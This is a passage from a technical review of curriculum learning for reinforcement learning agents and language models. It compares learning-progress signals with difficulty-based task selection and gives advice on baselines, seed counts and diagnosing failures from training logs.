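*Ladders of Thought* (Liu, Magelinski and colleagues, 2026) returns to measuring improvement. The method creates easier versions of each problem by replacing some of the given facts with a conclusion that follows from them. "Ana has 3 apples, buys 4 and gives away 2" becomes "Ana has 7 apples and gives away 2". It then groups the problems by the number of reasoning steps left, for example one to three, four to five, and six or more.

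A bandit chooses among the groups. At regular intervals, the system measures accuracy on each group and calculates:

reward = current accuracy − moving average of past accuracy

The reward is learning progress in the strict sense, measured by category. If accuracy on a category is 0.40 and its moving average is 0.32, the reward is 0.08. Once accuracy stops changing, the moving average reaches the same value and the reward falls to zero, even if the model still solves only half the problems.

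The reward can be negative. If a group's accuracy falls to 0.30 while the average is 0.36, the reward is −0.06, and the model practices that group less. Absolute learning progress would make the model practice it more, so this method lacks the protection against forgetting that the absolute version gave the Minecraft agent.

Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on solutions written by a stronger model, and compared their method with ordinary training on the original problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of five answers was right. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 34.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8.3% to 40.4% on AddSub, a set of simpler arithmetic problems. Results were mixed on tests of multi-step questions in ordinary language. On one of these tests, MuSiQue, the same model's accuracy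 fell from 43.6% to 24.0%.

The method also adds thousands of easier problems, so most of the comparison is weak evidence about the bandit itself. A more direct test used the same rewritten problems with different schedules. The bandit reached the highest average accuracy on the mathematics tests, ahead of random order and both fixed orders. On GSM8K's validation problems, however, the model also learned quickly and reached high accuracy with random order.

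This was supervised training, so it isn't evidence that the same signal works in reinforcement learning. A model that copies worked solutions can learn from a problem it always fails, which a model trained with GRPO can't do. But the extra computation is not a strong reason to avoid the signal. The bandit accounted for only 3–8% of training time, and in reinforcement learning the answers generated for training already provide a success rate for each category. A method like SEC could subtract a moving average from that rate without generating more answers, although the difference would be noisier because each batch contains different problems.

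### Actor-Curator

Gu and colleagues measure improvement on individual problems rather than categories. In their method, a small language model, the curator, scores random candidate problems, and the larger model in training, the actor, practises a selection of them. After each update, the system uses the answers already written to estimate how much the actor's success probability on each problem has changed. The curator then learns from these estimates in two steps:

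1. The system divides the estimated change by the probability of having selected the problem. If two problems show equal improvement and one was half as likely to be selected, its result counts twice as much. This compensates for problems that seldom come up.
2. The curator's update raises the scores of problems with large corrected improvements, but limits how much any score can change at once.

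The system estimates learning progress over a single update, which is p(m, t + 1) − p(m, t) in the notation used earlier. It therefore misses tasks on which the model starts to improve only after many updates. If every answer to a problem fails, the estimate is zero.

The estimate also measures how much the actor improved on a problem, which can differ from how much training on that problem caused it to improve. Each update combines all the selected problems, so if practice on problem A makes the actor better at problem B in the same batch, the improvement counts toward B's estimate. If practice on A helps with a problem outside the batch, the system doesn't record that improvement.

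Gu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an idealised version of the curator can fall short of always choosing the best available problem. Over T steps, the total shortfall grows no faster than T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V measures how much the problems' usefulness changes during training. If usefulness keeps changing at a steady rate, V and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the average shortfall per step will shrink.

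In the earlier results with a 3-billion-parameter actor, Actor-Curator beat uniform sampling on every full test except MATH500. The table gives the highest scores on harder subsets of the puzzles during the first 100 training steps.

| Hard subset | Uniform sampling | SEC | Predicted success near 50% | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 41.0 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Zebra | 30.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 34.5 |
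| ARC-1D | 19.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 31.0 |

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, SEC did worse than uniform sampling on the hard Zebra and ARC-1D puzzles. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it beat random order on similar puzzles with a model of the same size. Gu and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and looked only at the first 100 steps, so a curriculum's advantage may depend on the training set-up as well as the signal.

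Gu and colleagues also report results with a Llama model of similar size and gains with ordinary GRPO. By their measure, the curator reached comparable accuracy up to 80% faster than the alternatives. It did worse when they trained it only to predict improvement, without the bandit update. The curator's size made little difference in the long run. As training continued, the curator moved from easier problems to harder ones, although it had no difficulty labels.

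### How far to move towards harder problems

SEC and many filters favour problems that the model solves about half the time. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* tested whether training should stay at this level or move to harder problems. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with GRPO. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and only problems within the current success-rate band contributed to the update.

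| Band | Correct answers out of eight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5–7 |
| 2 | 4–6 |
| 3 | 3–5 |
| 4 | 2–4 |
| 5 | 1–3 |

One curriculum stayed in band 3 throughout. Another moved through all five bands, choosing problems by their current difficulty and using a form of learning progress to decide when to change bands. Every 50 updates, the researchers tested the model on 128 problems reserved for the current band. If accuracy did not exceed its previous best by more than 0.0107 over the next 100 updates, they returned to the best checkpoint and moved to the next band.

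The threshold is small for a test of this size. With eight answers to each of 128 problems, the difference between two tests has sampling noise of roughly 0.015 to 0.02, so chance will sometimes prolong a stage or end it early.

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.22% |
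| Band 3 throughout | 64.49% |
| Staged curriculum, best checkpoint in band 4 | 65.91% |
| Staged curriculum, after 100 updates in band 5 | 64.05% |

Staying at medium difficulty gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. Moving to band 4 improved accuracy in all three runs, but continuing into band 5 reversed the gain each time. In the run the researchers describe in detail, accuracy on the problems reserved for band 5 also fell, from 52% to 45%.

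The differences are small. The staged curriculum beat the fixed order by about nine of the 1,319 test problems, and by only three in one run. However, the comparison gives the alternatives an advantage. The researchers reported each alternative's highest test score at any point, but chose the staged curriculum's band 4 checkpoint without looking at the test. The staged curriculum also had fewer training problems, because the researchers set some aside to decide when to move on.

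The fixed order came second even though its difficulty estimates became outdated. At step 5,500, the next 500 problems had an average success rate of 40% in the original measurements, but the current model solved 56%. Accurate, up-to-date difficulty estimates may therefore matter less than a general movement towards harder problems. The study used one small model and one dataset, and no run started in band 5, so the decline may depend on the training that preceded it.

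### Game-playing agents

Some large systems use task selection, though their developers describe it in less detail. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent, built on a Gemini language model, that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. Its training uses a different method of task selection at each of two stages.

During the main reinforcement learning stage, the agent practised tasks that people had suggested or completed. The developers removed any that a person could not finish within a time limit. This filter excludes very hard tasks, but it depends on human performance rather than the agent's.

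In a later experiment, the agent practised in games it had not trained on before. One Gemini model, the task setter, proposed tasks that looked achievable from the agent's current situation, and another scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The developers write that the task setter can track performance within an episode to focus on tasks that are "likely to provide learning progress". They cite OMNI, which combined measured progress with a language model's judgement. Jeff Clune, who worked on OMNI and the Minecraft curriculum, is also on the SIMA team.

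The main text doesn't give a formula for learning progress or say how much it influenced the choice of tasks. It describes a different signal in more detail. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the task setter received the agent's evaluation results and focused on its weaker skills, such as using the crafting menu. This is not necessarily a progress signal, because a weak skill may be improving quickly or not at all. After this training, the agent could get much further in the game and build a shelter within an hour.

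SIMA 2's clearest improvement came on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, without the task setter. At first the agent reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of these tasks, and eventually on all of them. This shows that the agent could learn from its own scored attempts, but it provides no evidence about task selection. The main text does not compare the task setter with random tasks or with a version of it that ignores the agent's results.

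### Mathematical proofs

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a Gemini-based system translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

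A component called the matchmaker decides which statements AlphaProof attempts and how much search to use. The supplement to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, lists its sampling weights:

| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

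AlphaProof's matchmaker is a tenth as likely to choose an undecided statement as an interesting one, and a thousandth as likely to choose a fully proved one. The supplement doesn't define "interesting". If it means that AlphaProof proves the statement in some attempts but not others, the rule is close to a success-rate filter, with a small share of practice on other statements. The listed settings don't include a measure of improvement, but they don't fully describe how the matchmaker works.

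For a statement that AlphaProof has never proved, the search starts with 250 simulations, meaning steps that explore possible continuations of a proof. This number grows by 17% after each failure and reaches its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. Each new attempt is therefore more likely to succeed, whereas most curricula can only repeat an unsolved task under the same conditions. The matchmaker also directs half of the attempts towards disproving the statement, so a false statement can still lead to a successful proof.

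For very hard problems, Hubert and colleagues train AlphaProof further on variants of the target problem. On Olympiad number theory, this raised the share of problems solved from 61.3% to 70.3%. However, it used 50 days of processor time per problem, compared with 12 hours for search alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better practice problems.

### General-purpose language models

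Published descriptions of general-purpose models include simpler rules that don't measure how success rates change over time. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it on easy problems for a set number of steps before switching to hard ones. The Kimi k1.5 technical report also describes sampling problems in proportion to 1−p, where p is the model's success rate on a problem, which favours problems with low success rates.

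A technical report can establish that a developer used a particular rule to select tasks, but the developer may also have used others, including learning progress, that the report doesn't mention. Developers often leave out details of how they select training data, and a report may describe only the last of several rounds of selection.

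## Testing whether a progress-based curriculum helped

Testing whether a curriculum helped requires a controlled comparison, in which researchers train several agents with the curriculum and several without it, keep everything else the same, and test all of them on the same tasks. Small choices in the test's design can change which method appears better.

### What to compare with

Beating uniform sampling shows only that some form of selection helped. Each baseline below rules out a different simple explanation.

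| Baseline | How it chooses tasks | Explanation that a win rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | All tasks equally often | Any mixture of these tasks would have done as well |
| Intermediate difficulty | By p(1−p) or a success-rate band | The gain came only from skipping mastered and impossible tasks |
| Hand-made order | From easy to hard on a fixed schedule | A person's guess at the order would have done as well |
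| Target only | Only the task that counts | The agent didn't need the other tasks |
| Shuffled scores | Each task gets another task's progress score | Concentrating on any few tasks would have done as well |

The shuffle has to stay fixed during a run. If it changed at every decision, every task would get about the same amount of practice in the long run, and the baseline would be close to uniform sampling.

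Another useful baseline measures the success rate on each problem once, before training, and never updates it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, included two such baselines when training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. The curriculum under test, TSC, sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight answers the model gets right before training. During training it favours the bins whose rewards currently vary most, so it measures intermediate difficulty rather than progress. The table shows results with eight problems per training step and eight answers per problem.

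| Method | Accuracy on new problems | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.24% | 64 |
| Drop problems solved 0 or 8 times before training | 41.22% | 64 |
| Fixed weights favouring hard but solvable problems | 41.57% | 64 |
| TSC | 42.25% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.51% | 137 |

The two fixed rules achieved half to two thirds of TSC's gain over uniform sampling. Without this comparison, a reader might have credited the whole gain to updating the estimates during training.

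A test of task order should compare the same tasks in different orders. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a generated curriculum of six environments with random sequences of six, and with the same random sequences sorted by complexity. Agents reached 100% success with the generated curriculum and at most 63% on average with the random baselines. The number of environments can't explain this gap. But the generated curriculum contained different environments from the baselines, so the test doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of content.

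### Tuning both sides

A curriculum changes the size of the updates, so it may need a different learning rate from uniform sampling. Koyluoglu tuned the rate separately for each method in ten batch configurations. With eight problems and eight answers, TSC's best rate was eight times that of uniform sampling. TSC's average advantage was 0.64 percentage points when each method used its own best rate. In the configurations where both methods had tried a rate of 10⁻⁵, TSC's advantage at that rate was 0.26 points. When both used 2 × 10⁻⁵, it was 1.31 points.

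Which method scored higher also depended on the shape of the batch. Uniform sampling was ahead by 0.33 points with four problems and 16 answers to each, while TSC was ahead by 2.07 points with 32 problems and four answers to each. Results reported for only one learning rate and one batch shape could therefore support either method.

### Counting every rollout

The budget should include every rollout a method uses to choose tasks, even those that never contribute to an update. DAPO had the highest accuracy in Koyluoglu's comparison, but it discarded half of the groups it generated and used 2.1 times as many rollouts as TSC.

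Koyluoglu's efficiency figures for TSC count only the rollouts generated during training, not those used to build the bins. To build them, the untrained model answers 37,970 problems eight times each, which takes about 304,000 rollouts, while the 250 training steps in the table used 16,000. Leaving out the preparation is reasonable for a team that reuses the bins over many runs, but a single run would need 19 times as many rollouts for preparation as for training. A progress curriculum that retests every task at each decision has the same problem, because the retests also take rollouts. Final tests can be left out of the count if their results don't influence the curriculum and every method gets the same tests.

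### Fixing the test before training

Researchers should decide before training which tasks to evaluate on and how to weight them. Sullivan and colleagues point out that returns during training can rise simply because the curriculum has chosen easier tasks, so they can't replace this evaluation.

The choice of test can also determine which method does best. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) compared curricula for simulated robots that move along obstacle courses. One method, SPDL, steers practice towards a bell-shaped distribution of tasks, but the test tasks were spread evenly. Agents trained with SPDL did significantly worse than agents trained on random tasks in 11 of 15 experiments. Romac and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch, so we can infer little from the result about how SPDL would do on the distribution it was designed for.

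A test report should give mean success and coverage separately. An agent that always solves 30 of 100 tasks and an agent that solves all 100 tasks 30% of the time both have a mean success of 30%, but the second can solve many more tasks at least some of the time. Any single success-rate threshold for coverage favours some methods, as the 5% threshold did in Minecraft. Pappalardo and colleagues avoid this by plotting the share of goals whose success rate is above each possible threshold.

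The number of goals achieved "at least once" also depends on how long the test is, because rare successes are more likely to occur in a longer test.

Koyluoglu makes a similar distinction for language models, using 16 answers to each of 500 test problems. Averaged over the ten configurations, TSC raised the share of correct answers from 40.9% to 41.6%, and the share of problems solved all 16 times from 14.2% to 15.1%. The share solved at least once was 75.0%, compared with 75.5% for uniform sampling, so the model had become more consistent without solving a wider range of problems.

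### How many agents to train

Two agents trained the same way can end up with very different abilities because of their random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds, split into two groups of five. The groups differed "significantly" in a statistical test, with p = 0.0016, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference between the groups.

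Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to plan for this. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If σ is the standard deviation across runs and δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs per method is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. For a difference of 6 percentage points and a standard deviation of 5:

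n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 36 ≈ 10.9

Each method therefore needs about 11 runs. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test when the two methods' results may have different variances. That test accounts for the uncertainty in σ and raises the number to 12. With five runs per method, it would detect this difference only about 40% of the time. Detecting a difference half as large, 3 points, would take 44 runs per method.

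Comparing a curriculum with five baselines gives five chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by five, which raises the number of runs needed in the 6-point example to about 17 per method. Testing each agent for longer can't replace these runs, because it measures that agent more precisely but doesn't measure how much agents vary between training runs.

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by pairing them, which means starting both methods from the same seed and analysing the difference within each pair. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate s, the standard deviation of these differences. The number of pairs needed is then about 7.84 × s² / δ², where δ is the difference to be detected. If s is 5, that gives six pairs. If the two runs in a pair are unrelated, s is 7.1 and the formula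 gives 11 pairs, so pairing saves no runs. Agents trained with different curricula soon practise different tasks, so pairing may help very little.

### A method that beat learning progress

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (Willems, Lahlou and Bengio, 2020) reports one of the clearest results against learning progress. Willems and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid, a grid world where agents find keys, open doors and pick up objects. Their progress-based curriculum fits a line to the last ten returns on each task and assigns practice in proportion to the slope's absolute value, with 10% of practice reserved for uniform sampling. They chose this version because it had done better than Matiisen and colleagues' Window teacher.

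A run with three tasks showed two kinds of wasted practice. The agent had to open a locked door in the first task, also pick up a box in the second, and do both with a ball blocking the door in the third. At first it earned nothing on any task, so the slope of every return was zero and the two harder tasks got 66% of practice, the same share as under uniform sampling. Around step 500,000, the agent had learned the first two tasks but still spent 90% of its practice on them, because their returns were still changing slightly while the return on the third stayed at zero.

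The alternative that Willems and colleagues propose uses a mastering rate:

mastery = (recent return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

All three returns are averages over recent attempts. A person supplies initial guesses for the lowest and highest, and also states which tasks should come before which. Before some smoothing between neighbouring tasks, the priority of a task is:

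(mastery of weakest prerequisite)⁶ × [0.6 × (1 − mastery) + 0.4 × |progress|] × (1 − mastery of weakest successor)

The sixth power almost excludes a task until the agent is ready for it. If a prerequisite is at 50% mastery, the first factor is only 0.016.

Ten agents trained with each method. On KeyCorridor, a set of six tasks, the median agent trained with the progress rule had a return near zero on the three hardest tasks after 10 million steps. With the mastering-rate rule, at least three quarters of the agents had returns above 0.8 on those tasks after 6 million steps. On ObstructedMaze, another set of six tasks, agents trained with the progress rule had almost no success on any task, while those trained with the mastering-rate rule succeeded on most of them.

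The winning method, the mastering-rate rule, was the only one given the order of the tasks, and it also used progress for part of its score. A fairer test of learning progress would have compared this method with a rule that combined the same prerequisites with progress alone. Willems and colleagues also tuned their own method's settings but took those of the progress rule from the earlier paper.

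Unequal batch sizes also weaken their results on adding decimal numbers. They counted the training examples each method needed to reach 99% accuracy, but used batches of 1,024 for the progress methods and 128 or 64 for their own. Their method therefore updated the network 8 to 16 times as often for the same number of examples.

These objections weaken the comparison but not the diagnosis of wasted practice.

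### A benchmark that learning progress won

In 2021, Romac and colleagues ran a much larger test, comparing seven curricula with randomly chosen tasks. They tuned each method over the same number of settings and trained at least 32 agents per method in every experiment. Each experiment made the simulated walking task difficult in a particular way. The table shows the percentage of test courses mastered when every method received all the expert knowledge it could use.

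| Difficulty | Random tasks | ALP-GMM | GoalGAN | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 80% of tasks impossible | 18.0 | 48.4 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Half the tasks trivial | 18.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
| Agent reset twice during training | 27.8 | 43.0 | 23.4 | 39.8 |
| Easy and hard tasks scattered | 30.3 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 17.0 |
| Several bodies and learning algorithms | 22.3 | 29.8 | 27.5 | 32.3 |

ALP-GMM chooses tasks by absolute learning progress. GoalGAN generates goals of intermediate difficulty, and ADR starts from one easy task and widens the range of tasks as the agent succeeds. In the first experiment, ADR's score fell from 45.3 to 7.8 when its starting task was random rather than easy. ALP-GMM scored 43.5 without any information about which tasks were easy.

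The reset experiment tests recovery from a sudden loss of every skill, which is easier to detect than gradual forgetting. GoalGAN did badly because it kept a store of goals that had suited the agent before the reset.

The researchers then trained a walker, a fish and a climbing chimpanzee on a harder set of courses. Agents trained with ALP-GMM mastered 26.4% of the test courses on average, compared with 16.9% for agents trained on random tasks. ALP-GMM was the only method significantly better than random throughout training. No method produced climbers that mastered more than 1% of their courses. Random practice on a simpler set of courses raised this to over 6%, so the progress-based methods had missed learnable tasks.

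The benchmark is strong evidence that absolute progress works for continuously varying tasks, but it isn't an independent test, because three of its four authors also created ALP-GMM. It also doesn't include a curriculum based directly on p(1−p).

### Tests in unfamiliar environments

In 2024, Sullivan and colleagues tested curricula on a wider range of games. They tuned every curriculum separately for each game, trying up to 15 combinations of settings for the Minecraft progress rule.

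| Environment | What counted as a task | Progress compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | A named goal, such as "collect coal" | Much better, but worse than p(1−p) |
| Procgen, ten games | One of 200 numbered levels | No overall gain |
| NetHack | A numbered starting world | Faster at first, lower in the end |
| Neural MMO, 128 agents | A map | No clear gain |

The reply for the last three games is that their tasks were poorly suited to any curriculum. A level's number doesn't identify a skill, and in NetHack two games with the same number can diverge within a few steps. These games also had no simple measure of success, so the researchers rescaled the agent's return to lie between 0 and 1. In NetHack they divided it by 1,000. If an agent always earned 500 points, p would be 0.5 and the learnability score would be the highest possible, even though the agent's results never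 varied.

Results from a hand-made curriculum in Neural MMO support this reply. The curriculum gave agents progressively harder objectives instead of different maps, and they did better on several measures than agents trained only to survive. But the reply doesn't apply to Crafter, where every goal had a clear test of success and p(1−p) still performed best. Sullivan and colleagues recommend p(1−p) as a first choice for new environments, and one version of it has no settings to tune.

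### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent results are more favourable to learning progress, though few include all the baselines above. For example, Pappalardo and colleagues' favourable Craftax result came without a p(1−p) baseline. *Learning What Matters* (2025) used progress to choose clusters of training examples, and got higher accuracy than when it chose clusters at random or by low, medium or high difficulty, after the same warm-up in every case. The medium-difficulty baseline helps rule out the explanation that the gain came only from avoiding very easy and very hard examples.

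Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, tested whether progress adds anything to the mean absolute advantage. They fit a line to each task's recent rewards and calculate:

score = mean absolute advantage × (1 + slope / sum of the sizes of all slopes)

Suppose two tasks have the same mean absolute advantage of 0.8, but the slope of the reward is 0.03 for the first and −0.01 for the second. The first task scores 1.4 and the second scores 0.6. Yu and colleagues report that choosing tasks by this score led to higher final averages than random sampling or curricula based on advantage alone, both for tasks at several levels of difficulty and for tasks from several domains.

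When learning stops, noise can influence the formula's scores as much as real progress does, because slopes of 0.0003 and −0.0001 produce almost the same scores as slopes a hundred times larger. The formula also reduces practice on tasks that the model is forgetting.

Koyluoglu tested the scheduler from SPaCe, which favours groups of problems with low rewards and penalises groups that stop improving. Training with it gave 40.65% accuracy, compared with 41.01% for TSC using the same groups. With only two runs per method, that gap is too small to show which is better. The untrained model had failed all eight attempts at more than half of the problems SPaCe chose, so the penalty had not moved practice away from such problems.

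Learning progress now also serves as a baseline. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* includes one that calculates absolute progress from two consecutive rewards. If those rewards are noisy, beating this baseline is only weak evidence that a method would also beat a version that smooths the rewards first.

### Finding the fault in the logs

Training logs can often show why a curriculum failed to beat its baselines. They should record each task's sampling probability, number of attempts, number of successes and time of last measurement.

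The sampling probabilities q show how selective the curriculum really is. A useful summary is the effective number of tasks:

effective number = 1 / (sum of q² over all tasks)

The effective number of tasks, which is one divided by the sum of the squared sampling probabilities, measures how evenly practice is spread. With 256 tasks, uniform sampling gives 256. A curriculum that puts 80% of practice evenly on ten tasks and spreads the rest over the whole set gives about 15. If the number stays near 256, the curriculum has hardly been tested, because it samples tasks almost uniformly.

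Researchers can check progress scores for noise by randomly splitting each task's attempts in half and calculating progress from each half. If the two sets of scores rank the tasks differently, the curriculum is mostly following chance. One remedy is to adapt the curriculum only when the data are good enough. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, favours weak application areas only if at least two areas have enough valid attempts and few software errors. Otherwise it returns to its basic mixture.

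Out-of-date scores can remove nearly all of a curriculum's benefit. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed the scores used by Prioritised Level Replay in Procgen, its advantage over uniform sampling shrank to almost nothing. They didn't repeat this test with learning progress.

Less waste in the training logs does not prove that a curriculum improved learning. TSC reduced the share of groups with identical rewards by 55% to 96%, depending on the batch configuration, but the size of this reduction did not correlate with the gain in accuracy.

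| Failure | How it shows in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing noise | The top tasks change at almost every decision, and two halves of the data give different rankings | Use more attempts or longer averages, pool similar tasks, and smooth before taking the absolute value |
| Cycles of forgetting | Success rises on one group of tasks while it falls on another, then the pattern reverses | Count losses as well as gains, and keep some practice on old tasks |
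| Stale estimates | Some tasks go unmeasured for a long time, and their success rates jump when they are next tested | Reserve rollouts for retesting, and divide each change by the time elapsed |
| Near-uniform sampling | The effective number of tasks stays close to the total, often with most progress scores at zero | Add easier tasks or partial credit, or use knowledge of prerequisites |
| Practice on capped tasks | Success stays flat below 100% while the task keeps a large share of practice | Separate the starting conditions, estimate the ceiling, or reduce practice after a long period without net change |
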